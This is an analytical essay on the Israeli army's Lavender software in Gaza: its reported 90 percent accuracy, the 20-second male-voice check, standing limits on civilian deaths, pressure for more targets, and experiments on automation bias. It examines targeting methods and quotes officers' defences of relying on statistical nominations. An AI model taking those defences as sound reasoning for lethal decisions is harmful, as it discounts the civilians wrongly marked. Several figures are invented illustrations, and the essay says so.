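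Records of the dead do not show how accurate Lavender was either. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a report republished by AURDIP, a French association of academics, describes the army's internal database of militants. Intelligence sources said that its count of militants killed was probably too low, because it left out members whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone using the database to check Lavender's nominations would find many dead men whose status the army had never established.

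### What the 10 percent leaves out

If the training data included civil defence workers and ministry employees, as one officer said, even a small effect on other civilians' scores would have made the list much less accurate, because civilians vastly outnumbered militants. Suppose 35,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants and Lavender marked 37,000 people with 90 percent precision. It would have wrongly marked about one civilian in 600. If including those workers in the training data raised that rate to one in 200, and Lavender still found the same militants, it would have wrongly marked about 11,300 civilians and its precision would have dropped to 75 percent.

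Human Rights Watch also warns that civilians would be at greater risk if Lavender's developers based its labels on the definitions of terrorism in Israeli military law in the occupied territories. Those definitions are broad, and in the West Bank the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know that the developers used these definitions.

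Abraham's sources said the people Lavender marked by mistake included relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. B. said most of the errors came from phones. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb that person at home with his family.

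It matters when the phone changed hands. If a civilian already had it when Lavender scored him, the nomination was wrong, and a careful checker could have caught the error by establishing who was using the phone. If the militant gave it away afterwards, the nomination was right and the sample would have counted it as correct, but the tracking software would still have led the army to the wrong man. Checking that the target was male would not have protected a son or brother who had the phone.

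Human Rights Watch concludes that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person, particularly in war, when people suddenly change numbers and devices. Its location data are also too imprecise to establish that someone is in a particular place. In *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), an article about *NAZA*, a soldier recalls a strike on the apartment of a man who had gone out and left his phone behind, so the strike would have missed him even if he had been correctly identified. His two young daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died. The article does not link the man to Lavender.

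Errors in locating people by phone add to errors in nominating them. If 90 percent of nominations were correct, and the phone led to the right man in 90 percent of those cases, 81 percent of strikes would be aimed at a militant who was actually there. The second 90 percent is invented, since nobody has published a figure for how often phone tracking failed.

The Unit 8200 commander's book lists frequent changes of phone or address among the grounds for a higher score. Before the war, such changes might have helped to distinguish militants from other people. But on 13 October 2023, about a week before adopting the list, the army ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave for the south within 24 hours. During the war, civilians fled from place to place and lost or shared their phones. If Lavender used these characteristics, which is not certain, the war would have made civilians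 look more like militants, increasingly so after the staff had finished their sample.

The 90 percent figure's largest omission is the harm to civilians near the target, even when the target is correctly identified. One officer told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another put the limit at 15. B. said the limit dropped to five after a week and later rose again. The army acknowledges using numerical thresholds but, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. That officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive.

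A., an officer who served in a target operations room, gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten other people, mostly women and children. If the army bombed 100 such homes, killing everyone inside, and 90 of the 100 targets were militants, the strikes would kill 90 militants, ten men marked by mistake and 1,000 other people. The 10 percent error rate would count only the ten mistaken targets, about 1 percent of the 1,010 civilians killed. Militants would make up about 8 percent of the dead, compared with about 9 percent if Lavender had made no mistakes.

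The calculation also explains why casualty figures are a poor test of Lavender's accuracy. IMI (2024), a publication from a German group that studies militarisation, compares the roughly 14,800 people reported killed by late November 2023 with an army estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 dead militants, which puts militants at 7 to 20 percent of the dead. IMI comments that the casualties hardly differed from those expected if the army had bombed a densely populated area at random. But accurate identification followed by strikes on family homes could produce the same proportion, and many people died in attacks unconnected with Lavender.

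### The officers' case for a statistical rule

Several officers knew about the errors and still thought relying on Lavender was reasonable. B. told Abraham that he trusted the statistics more than he trusted a grieving soldier, and that everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October. A grieving, exhausted or angry analyst may see guilt in an innocent phone call and may be harsher one day than the next, whereas software with a fixed threshold treats identical records the same way.

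Research on prediction supports part of this. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well trained professionals and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts who identified targets by hand, so it is possible that careful human review in October 2023 would have been wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

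Another officer defended the practice because it saved time. He thought verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, but verifying a junior militant was not. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. An analyst who spends an hour on one file has an hour less for other work, such as finding a rocket crew that is about to fire. A militant whom the army leaves alive because it could not complete his file may later kill soldiers or civilians. On this view, a commander who insists on individual checks is also choosing to let some people die.

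No one in war acts on certainty either. A soldier who shoots at an armed figure in a doorway may be less than 90 percent sure who it is. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues more generally, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), that people believe an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, even though they treat the testimony as individual evidence and a profile as mere statistics. If all evidence about a person rests on generalisations, it is hard to object to Lavender just for using them. The objection has to be that it used bad ones, or that better evidence was available.

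### Where the defence is weak

In comparing Lavender with a grieving soldier, B. does not address the fact that the 90 percent figure came from people checking files by hand. If human judgment is too unreliable to decide who is a militant, it is also too unreliable to establish that Lavender was right nine times in ten. B. could answer that the checkers worked more calmly than a soldier at the front, but that would mean the army had a third option, staff who could check files properly, at least for a few hundred people.

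Meehl's findings also apply less directly to Lavender. His studies compared formulas and professionals on the same cases, and researchers could later find out who had been right. The army often had no such feedback. IEMed (2025), a yearbook article from a Mediterranean studies institute in Barcelona, lists a lack of assessments after strikes and a high tolerance for error among the concerns about Israel's targeting systems. Without those assessments, nobody could learn whether a statistical rule that worked in October still worked in December.

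The software also allowed the army to pursue tens of thousands of people whom analysts would never have had time to nominate. Opinio Juris quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that "target expansion, not refinement" is the point of such systems. Suppose analysts had identified 500 people by hand and got a fifth of them wrong. They would have put 100 innocent people on the list, while software with half their error rate would put 3,700 innocent people on it if it marked 37,000. (The analysts' figures are invented.) A defender can reply that the longer list also contains many more militants, but that argument depends on the value of killing junior militants rather than on the software's superior accuracy.

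The argument about time has a similar gap. Saving effort on junior militants makes sense if a mistake only wastes a strike. But a mistake does the same harm to a civilian and his family whatever rank the army thinks he has, and a correct strike on a junior militant has less military benefit than one on a senior militant. The army would therefore have accepted the weakest identification for the people whose deaths had the least military value.

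The officers described putting hundreds of names into the tracking systems and waiting for the men to come home, so there was often time for an analyst to open the file while the software was running. The army was short of analysts, but the shortage was severe only because the list was so long. C., another officer, said that if one strike did not go ahead, there were "another 36,000 waiting", so the army would have lost little by skipping a doubtful name.

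B. also said, in the machine's favour, that it "did it coldly", which made the work easier. The Prindle Institute's *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority*, an ethics commentary, quotes the same remark as a warning and argues that people cut off from the causes and consequences of their actions lose some of their conscience. Both views could be right, because distance may protect a suspect from an analyst's anger and also remove the unease that would have led the analyst to look at the file again.

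### Whether an average can justify killing one person

Suppose all these practical problems disappeared and Lavender really was right 90 percent of the time. Any one nomination would then probably be correct, but an officer who approved all 37,000 on that basis would almost certainly approve the deaths of thousands of people who were not militants. He could not identify those people from the average accuracy rate.

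Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through imaginary court cases. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. The chance that any given spectator didn't pay is 50.1 percent. Civil courts normally decide for whichever side is more probably right, so it seems the organisers should win a case against any spectator they sue. By the same reasoning, they should win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Most people find this unjust, and many still do if 90 percent of the crowd didn't pay, even though the court would then be right far more often.

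Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the injustice comes from a missing causal connection. A witness who saw a man climb the fence remembers it because he climbed it, but the number of unpaid seats has no such connection with anything he did. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test of whether the evidence would probably have been different if the person were innocent. A witness would probably not report an honest spectator climbing the fence, but the number of unpaid seats would be practically the same whether or not this man had paid. They add that punishing people on such evidence gives them little reason to behave well, since their conduct barely affects the case against them.

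Lavender's scores do not fall clearly on either side of this line. They use data about the particular person, and some of those data may pass both tests. A man may have regular calls with a squad commander because he serves in the squad, and he probably would not have them if he were a teacher. A name he shares with a militant fails both tests, because he would have the same name whatever his job. The history of a second-hand phone also fails both. Two people could have the same high score, one because of such calls and the other because of a shared name and a second-hand phone.

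An analyst who opened the two men's files could tell their cases apart, but according to the officers, the army no longer required anyone to open them. An officer who saw only that Lavender had marked both men would know that about nine in ten such marks were correct. His evidence about each man would be much like the evidence against a spectator at the rodeo, even though the software had used far more information.

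A defender of the army could fairly argue that it should require less proof than a criminal court and accept a higher risk of error, because an army that spares a militant may lose soldiers, while letting off a gatecrasher loses the organisers the price of a ticket. The laws of war still presume that a person is a civilian, though, and the argument is a weaker reason for ignoring evidence already in the file. Cohen's organisers had no tickets to check because they had issued none, but the Israeli army had the raw intelligence on the people it marked, and the officers said they did not have to look at it.

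## The twenty-second check and the demand for more targets

According to B., the remaining check took about 20 seconds per person, and he did dozens a day. He checked only whether the person Lavender had marked was a man, which he said one could quickly tell from the voice. He told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The army checked that targets were male because it assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad included no women. If Lavender marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. But about half the people in Gaza would pass this check.

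### What the check could catch

Suppose Lavender nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants, in line with the 10 percent error rate the officers reported. Suppose also that 10 of those 100 are women, a number invented for this example. An officer who identifies every target's sex correctly removes the 10 women and approves the other 990 people, including 90 men who are not militants. The check raises the share of correct nominations from 90 percent to about 91 percent.

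The work takes about five and a half hours, or 33 minutes for each error found. If officers then spent half an hour on each of the remaining 990 files and caught 60 of the 90 errors in them, they would need 495 hours, or more than eight hours per error. The check would therefore make sense as a quick filter before a fuller review, but the officers described it as the only check on whether an alleged junior militant belonged on the list.

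How many errors the check caught depended on how many of the wrongly marked people were women. If Lavender had picked civilians at random, about half of its mistakes would have been women, and the check would have caught them. But most of the mistakes the officers described involved men. The check might catch a wife who had a militant's phone, but not a brother who had it, and it would not reliably catch a boy. One officer said that Lavender marked some minors, and that operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition".

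Some soldiers had another way to confirm identity. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, reported that the army obtained real-time photos of people inside their homes and compared them with photos in the Lavender database. Soldiers could tell from this that the brother had the phone, but not whether the man in the photo was a militant. Some worried that nobody had confirmed that the people they matched were still active members. A soldier also said that some of the people in the photos might have been relatives, and that commanders accepted that they would die in the attack too.

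The army's answer is that none of this could have been enough under its rules, which require an analyst to examine each case independently.

### What a longer check would have cost

At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak would take about 206 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews. Dwoskin reported the three-minute and five-hour times as the shortest and longest that analysts needed to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel. The half-hour review and the 12-hour working days are assumptions. The last column divides the work among the roughly 300 soldiers who, according to the NZ Herald text, worked around the clock in the army's targeting centre early in the war.

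| Time per person | Total hours for 37,000 people | Analysts needed to finish in two weeks | Hours for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 to 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 11 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 110 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 1,100 | 617 |

Reviewing each person on the list for half an hour would have kept 110 analysts busy for two weeks, a large but possible commitment for an army at war. Spending five hours on each person would have occupied all 300 soldiers for more than seven weeks, with no time for anything else, so the volume did rule out a deep investigation of every name.

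The army also needed to review only the people it was about to attack, not all 37,000 at once. By the 35th day of the war, it had announced strikes on 15,000 targets, according to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, an article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. That averages about 430 a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 18 analysts working 12-hour days, and the 15,000 included buildings and other sites as well as people. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers about the targeting systems, calculated that the army hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. If it had kept that up for a full day, half-hour reviews would have required 120 analysts.

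B.'s workload makes it harder still to blame the volume for the short checks. If "dozens" meant 60 people a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total, at 20 seconds each. Three hours a day would have allowed him three minutes for each person. He no doubt had other duties, but somebody had decided to give them priority over longer checks.

Analysts are not interchangeable, though these calculations treat them as if they were. Reading intercepted messages takes good Arabic and some knowledge of how Hamas works, and a soldier from another department cannot learn either in a week. Dwoskin's sources said the army had partly caused the shortage of such people. Under Yossi Sariel, the commander who wrote the 2021 book about the "human bottleneck", Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists and hired engineers. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share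 of a decade earlier. Sariel had predicted in his book that within five years technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts. But an internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic-language software failed to interpret important slang.

The officer who said there was no time to incriminate every target also said that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior target. If he meant this literally, he would have skipped the review even with analysts to spare. This is only one officer's view, but it fits the arithmetic better than the claim that scrutiny was impossible. The army could have done a moderate review of the people it attacked, and a deep review if it had attacked fewer of them.

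### Where the pressure came from

The demand for targets began before officers had permission to adopt Lavender's list. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with fighting still under way in southern Israel, an order widened the range of targets and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters. According to the summary of the New York Times investigation in *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, these officers could approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. With more people able to approve strikes, the army could approve more of them without shortening any single decision. These officers also ranked lower than those who had previously held this authority, so they were probably less able to resist a superior who wanted more strikes.

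Two days later, on 9 October, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded a much faster pace, according to Nahum Barnea, an Israeli columnist for the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and its website Ynet. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, relays Barnea's account of the meeting. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army was bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When he heard that the army lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he said he was not interested in targets and told the army to take down houses.

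Ben Daniel (2026) repeated the story on 30 November 2026 in the article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. In TRT Haber's summary of the article, Halevi reported 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours rather than 1,500 a day, and explained that these were the targets the army had approved. The two versions differ on how fast the army was already bombing. Barnea's sources are also anonymous, and Anzalone prints no reply from Netanyahu.

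In both versions, Halevi says the army could not bomb faster because it was short of usable targets. Netanyahu reportedly told it to bomb without them. The army had used the Gospel since 2021, and Dwoskin's sources dated Lavender to 2020, although TRT Haber's summary puts the use of AI systems after the meeting, as though they were the army's response. The meeting may have increased demand for the targets the software could supply, but it does not explain why the army had the software.

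Officers lower down described similar pressure. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit, "Bring us more targets." According to Ynetnews's account of the Guardian's report, an officer said "they were always pressuring us" because the army had to dismantle Hamas at any cost. B. and this officer may be the same person, since the Guardian and Abraham drew on the same six officers.

On days when nobody's score was high enough to authorise a strike, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". To use invented scores, if the threshold dropped from 80 on Monday to 70 on Tuesday, a man with a score of 75 would become a target, although nobody had learned anything new about him. The threshold would have dropped because B.'s superiors wanted more strikes. If an officer checks only that the target is male, this man passes as easily as one with a score of 95.

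The officer who added about 1,200 people to the tracking system had a similar reason. Attacks had fallen, and adding more people made sense to him at the time. At half an hour per person, reviewing 1,200 people would take one analyst 600 hours, or fifty 12-hour days. He later considered it a serious decision and said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

The army has answered these claims mostly in general terms. In a statement relayed by Ynetnews, it said that it attacks only military targets and military operatives and examines exceptional incidents. The IDF's page does not mention slow days, a score threshold or pressure on intelligence staff. Under the procedure it describes, though, a shortage of targets could not change who counts as a target, because every person must meet the same legal definition. Adding 1,200 people to a tracking system would also not mean approving 1,200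 strikes, because a commander would still have to decide on each one. B. described a much shorter process, in which a marked man "immediately became a target" as soon as he was at home.

### Civilian limits as approval in advance

The laws of war prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Normally a commander weighs the two for each strike. If Abraham's sources are right, the standing limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths largely settled this question in advance for junior militants, whatever the man's importance or age.

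With a standing limit of 20, an officer who expects a strike to kill 18 civilians only has to compare two numbers. He does not have to explain why killing this particular man is worth 18 other lives. Whoever set the limit did not know the house or who lived there, and the officer who does know no longer has to weigh that information. Abraham's sources said the fixed numbers saved time, which helped the army use Lavender at scale.

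The officers considered this a break with the past. A. said the army's international law department had never given such "sweeping approval" for so much collateral damage. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level militant. An interviewee in *NAZA* said that 20 became "the benchmark" for the lower ranks of Hamas and that the orders were official.

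Accounts differ on when the limits changed. The New York Times found that the limit for planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October and dropped to 10 on 5 November. It also found that by late January 2024 almost all such strikes needed special approval. These dates come from Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*, which took them from another outlet's summary. B. remembered a drop to five after the first week. He may have been describing a separate rule for the people Lavender marked, or misremembering.

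B. said that the lower limit of five "made it really difficult for us to attack", because his unit could not bomb a house when the whole family was inside. So a low limit did stop strikes. The check on a target's sex could not have had nearly as much effect. If B. is right, the army had a restraint that worked in the first weeks of the war and then loosened it.

According to the army, the limits on expected civilian deaths determined only who could approve a strike. If so, a limit of 20 let a mid-ranking officer decide on strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians, and he should have refused many of them.

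Whether the limit was permission in advance or only determined who could approve which strikes depends on how often officers refused strikes below it, such as one expected to kill 12 civilians for an unimportant target. The army has not published those figures. A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

The estimate that officers compared with the limit could also be crude. One soldier told the Washington Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts estimated how many people were in the district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, and divided that figure by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light for the building, and a commander could decide whether to bomb it.

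In a hypothetical district with ten buildings of 40 residents each, the phone count indicates that 100 of the 400 people are still there. That is 25 percent occupancy, so the estimate is ten people per building. But those 100 people might have crowded into three buildings, with 40 in each of two and 20 in the third. A commander who bombed one of the full buildings would kill 40 people, though the estimate was ten, well under a limit of 20. The soldier objected that the method missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. He said the army might once have called residents to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. On its page, the IDF says that officers estimate collateral damage using "all reasonably available information".

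### How quick approval uses up a list

Together, the officers' accounts describe a loop. Software nominates people faster than analysts could, so officers shorten the check to keep up. Quicker approval allows more strikes, which use up the list sooner. Superiors then demand more targets, and the unit lowers the threshold to supply them. This adds people who are less likely to be militants, and officers spend the same 20 seconds checking each of them.

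An example with invented figures shows how the check affects the pace. Suppose a unit has 2,400 names, ten analysts working 12 hours a day, and enough aircraft for 400 strikes a day. At half an hour per name, the analysts can review 240 people a day, so the list lasts ten days. At 20 seconds per name, they finish the whole list in 80 minutes, and only the number of aircraft limits the pace. The list then runs out in six days, and the unit lowers the threshold to get another 2,400 names.

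Suppose 10 percent of the people on the first list and 40 percent of those on the second are there by mistake. Suppose also that the half-hour review catches two-thirds of the mistakes, while the check on sex catches the tenth in which the person is a woman.

| | First list, half-hour review | First list, sex check | Second list, sex check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants approved | 2,160 | 2,160 | 1,440 |
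| People approved in error | 80 | 216 | 864 |

The faster unit has approved 1,080 people in error by the end of its second list, compared with 80 for the slower unit at the end of its first. It has also approved 3,600 militants, compared with the slower unit's 2,160. A commander who counts dead militants will therefore see the faster process as a success, and no one will see the errors unless someone investigates who the dead were. According to TRT Haber's summary of his article, Ben Daniel maintains that the army recorded everyone it killed on the software's recommendation as a terrorist, so it could no longer audit the software's mistakes.

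The evidence for the loop is stronger for some steps than for others. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, boasted in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the army's new system produced 100 a day, about 730 times as many. He was talking about the Gospel, which mostly marks structures. Dwoskin reported separately that the army's stock of targets ran low soon after 7 October. The main source for the claim that strikes used up the names and the army then lowered the threshold is B., who said, "We finished [killing] our targets very quickly." No single officer described the whole sequence as a loop.

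The loop continues only if someone treats a drop in strikes as a problem to fix, and nothing in the software forces anyone to do so. A unit that has run out of people above the threshold could report that it has no one left to attack, and its superiors could accept fewer strikes. Raising the threshold would stop the loop, as would a limit on civilian deaths low enough to rule out most strikes on family homes. The army apparently tightened its limits from November 2023, which is evidence that commanders could slow the pace when they chose to.

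### Misplaced trust or obedience to policy

Two competing explanations for the empty check imply different remedies. One is automation bias, meaning that the officers trusted Lavender more than it deserved and stopped examining its recommendations. The other is that they were following a policy that did not require them to examine the recommendations.

B.'s testimony supports the policy explanation. An officer with automation bias overestimates the machine or his own contribution, but B. knew the reported error rate and put his own contribution at zero. Another officer told Abraham that mistakes were "treated statistically" and that the protocol was to proceed even when officers did not know whether the machine was right about a particular person. Both men seem to have understood the risk and accepted it because their superiors had. Abraham's sources said the army in effect asked them to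 treat Lavender's decision about a person as an order.

The army widened the range of targets and raised the civilian limit on 7 October. By the officers' account, it approved the general use of Lavender's list only about two weeks later, so excessive trust in Lavender cannot explain the earlier decisions.

But trust may explain why the army adopted the policy. B. said his unit checked at first whether the machine had become "confused", and relaxed after seeing that it was right most of the time. People often become less vigilant with a system that rarely fails. Whoever kept relying on the 90 percent figure after the threshold had dropped also trusted the software too much. The bias, if there was one, would then have affected the people who set the rules. An officer who followed those rules could have understood the software's flaws and still approved the same names.

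Some senior commanders may not have known that they were relying on software. Dwoskin's sources said that intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official said that "everything was treated as the same". If wartime reports also omitted this information, a commander giving final approval could not have taken extra care with Lavender's nominations, because he could not tell which ones they were. This weakens the army's argument that later stages of the process would catch what an intelligence officer missed.

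Neither explanation quite fits the officer who added 1,200 people, because he acted on his own initiative and did not say that he thought Lavender infallible. He saw that the number of attacks had fallen and acted to raise it. A policy can lead officers to do this without ordering it, if they know which number their superiors watch.

Several outside experts put the responsibility on people rather than software. In *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* (+972 Magazine, April 2024), the technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. The article quotes the army's spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said early in the war that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". But the legal scholar Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, in the same article, was struck by how much autonomy and reliability the army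 had attributed to the technology, which is closer to the idea of misplaced trust.

Ben Daniel goes further than Merchant and argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, the purpose of the approval step was to justify the strikes rather than restrain them. Netanyahu's reported outburst and B.'s description of himself as a stamp fit this theory, but the civilian limits fit it less well. If the army had wanted only legal cover, it would have had little reason to lower the limit to five, as B. said it did, and so prevent strikes his unit wanted to carry out.

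The best-informed doubt about the 20 seconds comes from a footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of automation bias among military cadets by three American researchers. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite Dwoskin's investigation as their source and leave the wider controversy outside the scope of their paper.

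Dwoskin's report supports part of this. If vetting took between three minutes and five hours, many analysts did far more than listen to a voice, and 20 seconds was not the norm throughout the army. Later articles have overgeneralized the 20-second figure. TRT Haber, for instance, gives it as the army's average, but B. was describing his own work at one stage.

But the same report also says that at the start of the war the army halved the human-derived intelligence soldiers needed to confirm a prediction from Lavender, from two pieces to one. One person told the Washington Post that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but that "they sometimes cut all the work". Another said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This is the check B. described, reported eight months later by a different newspaper, though the source could conceivably be one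 of Abraham's officers. Dwoskin's article gives no figure for how often this happened. The article is good evidence that the 20-second check was not universal, but it does not show that B.'s account was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also present two things as alternatives when both could be true. If commanders accepted a 10 percent error rate and told officers not to spend time reducing it, one would expect checks to take only a few seconds. Their own discussion of automation bias allows for this, because although they attribute over-reliance on such software mainly to human error, they make an exception for armies whose procedures instruct operators to follow recommendations without critical thinking. The officers who spoke to Abraham described something very close to that exception.

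The most likely explanation is therefore a policy that rested partly on misplaced trust and that units applied differently. One soldier told the Washington Post that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Better training might have helped those soldiers, but it would have made little difference to B., who already knew that his check could not reveal most of the mistakes and had no instruction to look further.

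## Experiments on people who check machine advice

We can't tell from the officers' testimony how far they acted out of trust in Lavender and how far out of obedience, because the same people who trusted it also had superiors shouting for targets and permission not to look further. Researchers can study trust in a machine without superiors giving orders. In a typical experiment, a volunteer judges a case, sees a machine's recommendation and is free to reject it. The researchers know the right answer and decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can count mistakes, which nobody could do in Gaza.

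These experiments look for automation bias and its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. An approver who often overrules a machine is therefore not necessarily a better check than one who rarely does.

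### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The most relevant experiments for Lavender use a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to the wing and tail shapes to look for. They completed five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features were hidden.

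After answering, the participant usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often in the harder rounds. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer on the AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people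 who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it.

The differences are modest. About half the advice was right, so many of the people who changed their minds improved their answers.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited by email, 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course grade. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a participant could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture.

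| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, views and knowledge of AI, and practice scores. On either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust more closely matched the quality of the advice, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

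The last row is less informative than it looks, because its count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues say they limited this analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds, would produce roughly 1,580 advised rounds in total, almost exactly the number in the table. If all of those rounds were counted, participants who were already right and kept their answer would have been recorded as rejecting correct advice. If about half the advice was correct, the 718 recorded rejections would mean that the public turned down nine correct recommendations in ten, which is hard to believe of people who did little better than a coin toss in practice. (These calculations are not in the study.) The finding that cadets were as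 averse to good advice as everyone else is therefore doubtful. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, because cadets presumably got more first answers right and so had more chances to be talked out of one.

The cadets also paid more attention than the matched public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This habit is sensible in ordinary life, but it did not help in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Lavender's users had also heard that staff had tested the system, so an officer who sensibly based trust on testing might have relaxed for the same reason as a careless one.

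Other differences limit what the comparison can show about officers at war. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so nobody had a long queue of cases or grew tired over weeks. No participant was in combat or had to explain a refusal to a superior. Participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas Lavender's users began with a name the software had already marked.

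### How a reliable machine weakens the check

People have less reason to stay alert when an adviser is usually right, so high accuracy can make them check less. Lavender was reportedly right nine times in ten. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies in which people worked with automation that sometimes led them into error. In a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, the review reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

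This is likely because people learn from their own checks. Checks on an erratic machine regularly find mistakes, so checking seems worthwhile. When most checks find nothing, as with a steady machine, the approver eventually stops looking.

The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. They had each image in front of them, along with a suggestion from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists dropped from 82 to 46 percent.

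Telling people an accuracy figure can have a similar effect. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In three of the four blocks, participants also saw the answer of a face-recognition program that was correct about 93 percent of the time. The program was the same in all three, but the researchers described it as 95 percent accurate in one block, 70 percent accurate in another and of unknown accuracy in the third.

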